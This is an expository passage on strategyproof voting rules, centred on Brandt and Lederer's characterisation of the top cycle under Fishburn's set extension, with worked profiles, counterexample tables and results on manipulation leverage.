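The theorem needs an odd number of voters, as Merrill (2011) pointed out in *Parity dependence of a majority rule characterization on the Condorcet domain*. One ballot can change a margin by at most 2. With an even number of voters, a Condorcet winner's margins are all at least 2, so a single voter can at most reduce them to ties and cannot make another alternative the Condorcet winner. With three alternatives, a rule could therefore elect b whenever a is the Condorcet winner, c whenever b is, and a whenever c is, and no voter could gain by lying.

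Neutrality excludes such rules. Campbell and Kelly proved in 2015 that with at least four alternatives and three voters, electing the Condorcet winner is the only strategyproof, anonymous and neutral rule on these profiles, whether the number of voters is odd or even. Powers and Wells (2023), in *Another strategy-proofness characterization of majority rule*, settled a case this left open, that of three alternatives and a number of voters divisible by four. Dasgupta and Maskin, in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, allowed other restrictions on preferences. They showed that if any rule satisfies strategyproofness and five further conditions on a domain, majority rule is the only one that does.

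These theorems support Condorcet's principle without assuming it, but they do not cover lies that leave no Condorcet winner. With the honest ballots abc, bca and cba, b is the Condorcet winner. If the third voter reports cab instead, the majorities form a cycle. If the rule then elects c, the third voter gains by lying, because he prefers c to b. To cover such cases, we need to know what the rule chooses at every profile.

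### Fishburn's extension

Suppose a voter prefers a to b to c. They presumably prefer {a} to {a,b}, but it is less clear how they compare {a,c} with {b}. Fishburn's extension, which Gärdenfors named after Fishburn in 1979, ranks sets only when the voter's ranking of the alternatives clearly settles the matter. A voter prefers the set X to a different set Y if

- they prefer every alternative in X but not in Y to every alternative in Y, and
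- they prefer every alternative in X to every alternative in Y but not in X.

With three alternatives there are seven non-empty sets and 21 pairs of sets. For a voter who ranks a above b above c, the extension ranks 16 of these pairs. It orders five of the sets, from best to worst, as {a}, {a,b}, {a,b,c}, {b,c}, {c}. It does not rank {a,c} against {b}, {a,b}, {b,c} or {a,b,c}, and it does not rank {b} against {a,b,c}.

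One justification for Fishburn's extension is that a chairperson will pick the winner from the choice set, and voters do not know the chairperson's ranking. A voter prefers X to Y if X leads to at least as good a result whatever the chairperson's ranking, and to a better one for some ranking. For a voter with the ranking abc, {a,b} and {a,c} are not comparable, because a chairperson with the ranking cab would pick a from the first and c from the second, while one with the ranking bac would pick b from the first and a from the second. Earlier impossibility theorems for set-valued rules assumed that an abc voter would lie to replace {a,c} with {b}, but Fishburn's extension does not.

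An SCC is strategyproof under Fishburn's extension if no voter can obtain a set they prefer by misreporting their preferences. Most rules fail even this weak condition. Brandt and Lederer give an example with two abc voters, two cab voters and one bca voter. If the bca voter reports cba, c becomes the Condorcet winner. The table compares the choice sets before and after the lie.

| Rule | Honest ballots | After the lie | Does the bca voter gain? |
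|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | {a,c} | {c} | yes |
| Borda | {a} | {a,c} | yes |
| Nanson, Black | {a} | {c} | yes |
| Minimax, Young, Kemeny | {a,c} | {c} | yes |
| Top cycle, Condorcet rule | {a,b,c} | {c} | not comparable |

The rules that return {a,c} have already excluded b, so the voter loses nothing by getting rid of a. Under the top cycle, the lie also removes b, the voter's favourite.

Only a few familiar rules are strategyproof in this sense. Gärdenfors showed in 1976 that the Condorcet rule and the rule that returns every alternative some voter ranks first are both strategyproof. Taradas Bandyopadhyay showed the same for the top cycle in 1983. The Pareto rule, which returns all Pareto-optimal alternatives, is also strategyproof.

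### Robust dominant set rules

The top cycle and the Condorcet rule are both dominant set rules, which always return a set whose members beat every outsider. Not every dominant set rule is strategyproof, so Brandt and Lederer add a robustness condition. A dominant set rule f is robust if f(R′) ⊆ f(R) whenever f(R) is dominant at R′. This means that if the set returned at one profile is also dominant at a second, the rule returns only members of that set at the second profile.

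A set is permitted for a robust dominant set rule if the rule returns it at some profile. By robustness, the choice set at any profile lies inside every permitted set that is dominant there, so the rule returns the smallest permitted dominant set. Conversely, any list of permitted sets that includes A defines a robust dominant set rule in this way. For the top cycle, every non-empty set is permitted. For the Condorcet rule, only A and the sets with one member are permitted. If only A and the sets that omit one alternative are permitted, the rule returns everything except a Condorcet loser.

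The main theorem of Brandt and Lederer concerns pairwise SCCs, which depend only on the majority margins. If a pairwise SCC is neutral, homogeneous and non-imposing, then it is strategyproof in Fishburn's sense if and only if it is a robust dominant set rule. Non-imposing means that for every alternative x there is a profile at which the SCC returns {x}.

This leaves only 2ᵐ⁻² neutral rules. Neutrality means that whether a set is permitted depends only on its size. Size 1 must be permitted because the rule is non-imposing, and size m is always permitted. Each size in between may or may not be permitted. With five alternatives there are eight such rules. For the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae, four of them return {a,b,c,d} and the other four return the full set A.

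All of these rules are Condorcet-consistent, and none uses the size of the majorities. The top cycle is the most selective of them, and the Condorcet rule is the least. Minimax and Kemeny's rule can elect *a* alone in a cycle because its only defeat is narrow, but under any pairwise rule that does this, voters can sometimes gain by lying.

### Why voters cannot manipulate these rules

Suppose the honest ballots give the choice set Y, and one voter's lie changes it to X, which that voter prefers to Y under Fishburn's extension. There are two cases.

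1. X contains alternatives outside Y. The voter prefers all of these to every member of Y. Since Y is dominant at the honest profile, its members beat the new alternatives there. The honest ballot already ranks the new alternatives above Y, so no lie can reduce these margins. After the lie, the members of Y therefore still beat the new alternatives. Since X is dominant at that profile, no alternative outside X can beat one inside it, so all of Y lies inside X. The members of Y therefore also beat everything outside X. So Y is still dominant, and robustness requires X to lie inside Y. This is a contradiction.
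2. X is a proper subset of Y. The voter prefers every member of X to every alternative that the lie removes. After the lie, X is dominant, so its members beat the removed alternatives. The honest ballot supports X against them at least as much as the lie does, so the members of X also beat them at the honest profile. They beat everything outside Y there too, because Y is dominant. So X was already dominant, and robustness requires Y to lie inside X. This is also a contradiction.

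The same argument works for a group of voters who lie together, provided that each of them prefers X to Y.

The top cycle is strategyproof even when voters can compare more sets than Fishburn's extension allows. If a lie removes some alternatives from the chosen set and adds others, the voter prefers every removed alternative to every added one. If it removes some and keeps others, the voter prefers at least one removed alternative to one that remains. If it keeps some and adds others, the voter prefers at least one kept alternative to one that was added.

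### Why no other pairwise rule works

The other direction is much harder. Adding two voters with opposite rankings does not change the outcome of a pairwise rule, so we can assume the profile contains a voter with any ranking we like.

Suppose a voter reorders some unchosen alternatives and the choice set of a pairwise rule changes from Y to X. Adding two voters with opposite rankings to the original profile leaves the margins unchanged, so the choice set is still Y. Let the first of these voters rank the same alternatives at the top in their original order, then the other unchosen alternatives, then the members of Y that are also in X, and finally the rest of Y. If this voter makes the same reordering, the margins change in the same way and the choice set becomes X. The voter prefers X to Y under Fishburn's extension, so the rule is not strategyproof. Reordering unchosen alternatives therefore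 never changes the choice set of a strategyproof pairwise rule. A similar argument shows that moving an unchosen alternative from the top of a ballot to the bottom never changes it either.

Brandt and Lederer do not assume Condorcet consistency. They derive it in the following way.

1. Since the rule is non-imposing, it returns {x} at some profile. On each ballot, move whatever is ranked above x to the bottom, one alternative at a time, until x is at the top. Then put the other alternatives in the same order on every ballot. None of this changes the choice set.
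2. All the ballots are now identical. By homogeneity, the rule also returns {x} for a single voter with this ranking, and for any number of copies of that voter.
3. Take any profile at which x is the Condorcet winner, and let c be its smallest margin. Start from c identical voters, so that x beats every rival by exactly c. Wherever the margin of some y over some z is too small, add a voter who ranks x last and z directly above y, and another with the opposite ranking. Let the former swap y and z, which raises the margin by 2. If the choice set changed, this voter would have escaped the outcome in which their last choice wins alone, so the rule would not be strategyproof. The rule must therefore still return {x}.
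4. Repeating step 3 produces the required margins. Since the rule is pairwise, it returns {x} at the original profile.

The rule is also strongly Condorcet-consistent, because it returns {x} only if x is the Condorcet winner. Suppose it returned {x} although some y beat x. We could raise y above every alternative except x, which would make y the Condorcet winner. This would move only unchosen alternatives, so the rule would still return {x}, contradicting Condorcet consistency. If y only tied with x, we could move y next to x on every ballot. Swapping the names x and y would then leave all margins unchanged, so by neutrality the rule would have to choose both or neither.

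It follows that no alternative can beat all the other members of the choice set unless it is the Condorcet winner. Suppose a did without being the Condorcet winner. Every alternative that beats or ties with a would then be outside the choice set. We could move these alternatives to the bottom of ballots until a became the Condorcet winner, without changing the choice set. But the rule would then have to return {a}, which contradicts the choice set having at least two members.

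This settles a cycle of three alternatives that beat all others. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, then b loses only to a, so the rule must choose a. It must choose b and c for the same reason. The same condition is not enough for larger cycles, since for the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae it allows {a,b,c}, which is also the uncovered set. To exclude such choices, Brandt and Lederer consider the smallest top cycle that the rule does not choose in full. They show that the rule omits exactly one member, and then rearrange the majorities until it has to choose that member. After proving that the choice set always contains the top cycle, they show in further steps that the rule is a robust dominant set rule.

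### Singling out the top cycle

An SCC satisfies set non-imposition if it returns each non-empty set of alternatives at some profile. By a second theorem, the top cycle is the only pairwise and homogeneous SCC that is strategyproof in Fishburn's sense and satisfies set non-imposition. The theorem does not assume neutrality.

The proof is the same as before except for the last step. Set non-imposition means that every non-empty set is permitted, so the smallest permitted dominant set, which a robust dominant set rule returns, is the smallest dominant set. Conversely, the top cycle returns every non-empty set X at some profile. By McGarvey's construction, there is an electorate in which all members of X tie with one another and beat everything else, so X is the smallest dominant set.

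Gibbard and Satterthwaite assumed that each alternative wins at some profile, and set non-imposition requires the same of every nonempty set of alternatives. Brandt and Lederer also justify it on efficiency grounds. Suppose every voter prefers all members of X to all other alternatives, and the majority comparisons within each of the two groups are all ties. A neutral pairwise rule can then return only X, the other group, or A. If it never returns X, it always includes alternatives that every voter ranks below all of X. This is a good argument against the Condorcet rule, which keeps alternatives that everyone ranks below a majority cycle. But the theorem depends on ties. With an odd number of voters, the top cycle never has exactly two members, so it violates set non-imposition if only those profiles are allowed.

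The efficiency condition requires that voters never all prefer another set to the choice set under Fishburn's extension. The top cycle satisfies it, and every majoritarian rule that does so always chooses from inside the top cycle. Since the choice set of every majoritarian rule that is neutral, non-imposing and strategyproof contains the top cycle, the top cycle is the only such rule that is also efficient. This characterisation replaces β⁺ in Bordes's theorem with strategyproofness, and the requirement of fineness with efficiency.

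### Dropping the conditions

Brandt and Lederer show that almost every condition in the main theorem is necessary. For each condition, the table gives a rule that violates it, satisfies the others and is not a robust dominant set rule.

| Condition dropped | Counterexample | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Strategyproof | Borda's rule | It can reject the Condorcet winner |
| Pairwise | Return every alternative that some voter ranks first | For adbc, bdac, cdab, it omits the Condorcet winner d |
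| Neutral | Return {a} if a at least ties with b and beats all others; otherwise apply the Condorcet rule | It returns {a} even if a only ties with b |
| Homogeneous | The top cycle with one-vote defeats counted as ties | For abc, abc, bac, it returns {a,b}, though a is the Condorcet winner |
| Non-imposing | none known | – |

It is an open question whether the theorem needs the last condition. If a neutral rule returns one alternative alone at some profile, it returns each alternative alone at some profile, so a counterexample would have to be a rule that never returns a single winner. The rule that always returns the whole set A is one such rule, but it is a robust dominant set rule and therefore not a counterexample.

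In the homogeneity example, doubling the electorate raises a's margin over b from 1 to 2, and the rule then returns {a}. The rule is not robust, but it is still a dominant set rule. If we replace homogeneity with the requirement that a rule return {x} when every voter ranks x first, the conditions still imply a dominant set rule, except when there are exactly four alternatives.

That exception is needed because of the uncovered set. When there are no majority ties and at most four alternatives, the uncovered set satisfies all the conditions of the main theorem but is not a dominant set rule. With five alternatives it is no longer strategyproof. Suppose three voters submit the ballots debca, cadbe and abecd. By majority, a beats b, d and e; b beats c and e; c beats a and d; d beats b and e; and e beats c. The uncovered set is {a,b,c}, because a covers d and b covers e. If the first voter instead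 reports edbca, e beats d. Since b does not beat d, b no longer covers e, and the uncovered set becomes {a,b,c,e}. The first voter prefers e to a, b and c, and so gains by misreporting. The top cycle contains all five alternatives in both cases.

The theorems also assume that the number of voters can vary. With exactly three voters, a margin of 3 means that they are unanimous, so the Pareto rule can be computed from the margins. The rule then satisfies every condition of both theorems, but for the profile abcde, cdabe, bcdae it returns {a,b,c}, which is not dominant because d beats a. For a fixed electorate, Brandt and Lederer suggest requiring the rule to be majoritarian. The result then needs at most m² + 2 voters. This bound is 27 for five alternatives, so the theorem does not apply directly to small committees.

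### The cost in Pareto optimality

The same profile shows that strategyproofness conflicts with Pareto optimality for these rules. Every voter prefers c to d, but all eight neutral rules in the main theorem return either {a,b,c,d} or A, both of which contain d.

Brandt and Christian Geist had already found a version of this conflict in 2016 with the help of a computer. They proved that no majoritarian SCC can be both Pareto-optimal and strategyproof in Fishburn's sense, given enough alternatives and voters. They also conjectured that, with at least five alternatives and no majority ties, the top cycle is the most selective majoritarian Condorcet-consistent rule that is strategyproof. A computer verified this for five, six and seven alternatives in 24 hours. Brandt and Lederer prove it for any larger number, with or without ties, in their main theorem.

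In 1979 Bordes considered a rule that deletes the Pareto-dominated alternatives before taking the top cycle. This rule avoids this conflict, is strategyproof in Fishburn's sense, and satisfies every condition of the main theorem except being pairwise. It is not pairwise because the margins alone do not determine whether the voters are unanimous, since a margin of 3 means unanimity among three voters but not among five.

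Deleting Pareto-dominated alternatives before computing the top cycle can give a different result from deleting them afterwards. With the ballots abced, bcdae and ecdab, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and all three beat e. Alternative e beats d, and d beats a, so the top cycle contains all five alternatives. Only d is Pareto-dominated, by c. Deleting d first leaves the top cycle {a,b,c}, because e beats none of the remaining alternatives. Computing the top cycle first and then deleting d leaves {a,b,c,e}. Brandt and Lederer report that this second method is not strategyproof.

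The top cycle of the Pareto-optimal alternatives always lies inside the ordinary top cycle, so it is Smith-consistent. This makes it an attractive rule for voters with strict rankings, and its only drawback is that it depends on the ballots and not just the margins. But Brandt, Christian Saile and Christian Stricker proved in 2022 that if voters may be indifferent between alternatives, no anonymous SCC is both Pareto-optimal and strategyproof in Fishburn's sense.

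### When voters can predict the tie-break

Fishburn's extension assumes that voters know very little about how the winner will be chosen from the choice set. If they know that a fair lottery will decide, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under the top cycle. Suppose each voter values their first choice at 1, their second at v and their last at 0. With the ballots abc, bca and cab, the top cycle gives each alternative a probability of 1/3, which is worth (1 + v)/3 to each voter. The bca voter can report cba and get c for certain, which is worth v. This is better if v is greater than ½.

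No other lottery solves the problem. Suppose that a rule always elects a Condorcet winner with certainty and that in this cycle it elects a, b and c with probabilities p, q and r. To deter the three possible lies, we need

q + vr ≥ v, r + vp ≥ v and p + vq ≥ v.

Adding these gives 1 + v ≥ 3v, so v is at most ½. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) proves more generally that, with four or more alternatives, no Condorcet-consistent rule that returns lotteries is strategyproof, even if every voter attaches the same known values to their first, second and later choices. Three voters are enough for some patterns of values, and five for the rest.

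Voters who know the order in which ties will be broken have even more scope to lie. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a lie can achieve in this case. A rule's manipulation leverage is the smallest number k such that a voter always does at least as well by casting an honest ballot and k or more extra copies of it as by casting any single dishonest ballot. A strategyproof rule has a leverage of 0.

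For example, suppose that one voter submits the ranking abc, 50 submit bca and 50 submit cab, and that c wins whenever it is in the top cycle. The majorities form a cycle, so the top cycle contains all three alternatives and c wins. If the abc voter reports bca, b has 51 of the 101 first places and wins, which the voter prefers to c. If the voter instead stays honest and 98 more abc voters join, a beats b and b beats c by 149 to 50, but c still beats a by 100 to 99, so the cycle remains and c still wins.

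The same example works for any neutral majoritarian rule that elects a lone voter's favourite, so every such rule has leverage of at least n − 2 when there are n voters. Fishburn's extension does not count this lie as a gain, because changing {a,b,c} to {b} also removes a, the voter's favourite. The voter has a reason to lie only because they know that a would lose the tie-break.

Using the size of the majorities does not help much. Suppose n is odd, and consider an election with (n − 1)/2 voters for each of abc, bca and cab. An anonymous Condorcet-consistent rule that elects a single one of these alternatives elects the last choice of one of the groups. Suppose it elects c, the last choice of the abc voters. Now remove all but one of the abc voters, which leaves n voters. The remaining abc voter can report bca and make b the Condorcet winner. Adding (n − 3)/2 copies of the honest ballot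 instead restores the first election, where c wins. The leverage is therefore at least (n − 1)/2. It is at most n − 1, because with that many extra copies the voter's favourite has a majority of first places.

The table gives the results of Berker and colleagues, some of which need mild conditions on the numbers of voters and alternatives.

| Rule | Manipulation leverage | 101 voters, 5 alternatives |
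|---|---|---|
| Borda | m − 2 | 3 |
| Plurality | about n/2 | 50 |
| Minimax | about n(m − 2)/(m − 1) | about 75 |
| Black, instant runoff | n − 1 | 100 |
| Any Condorcet-consistent rule, n odd | from (n − 1)/2 to n − 1 | 50 to 100 |
| Neutral majoritarian Condorcet-consistent rules | n − 2 or n − 1 | 99 or 100 |
| Every alternative ranked first by some voter | unlimited | unlimited |

Borda's leverage does not depend on the number of voters. With m alternatives, an honest ballot from a voter who prefers y to x gives y a lead of at least one point over x, and a lie can increase this lead to at most m − 1. The lie therefore gains at most m − 2 points, while each extra honest ballot gains at least one. Berker and colleagues prove that no anonymous rule that can elect every alternative has a lower bound that holds for electorates of all sizes.

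This is a strong result in favour of Borda's rule, but it describes the worst case. Condorcet-consistent rules have their high leverage at profiles where almost equal groups of voters form a majority cycle, and such profiles are rare in election data. The measure does not show how often a lie would succeed, or how much a voter would need to know about the other ballots to find a successful one.

The last row of the table shows how much manipulation depends on what voters know about the tie-break. Suppose one voter submits abc and another cab, and ties go to b, then c, then a. The rule that returns every alternative ranked first by some voter returns {a,c}, and c wins. If the abc voter reports bac, it returns {b,c}, and b wins. If everyone votes honestly, the rule returns {a,c} and c wins, however many abc voters join. Yet this rule is strategyproof in Fishburn's sense. Fishburn's condition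 suits elections in which a committee or a chairperson with unknown preferences will make the final choice. Where the law breaks ties in favour of the older candidate, as in France, voters can predict the tie-break, and manipulation leverage is more relevant.
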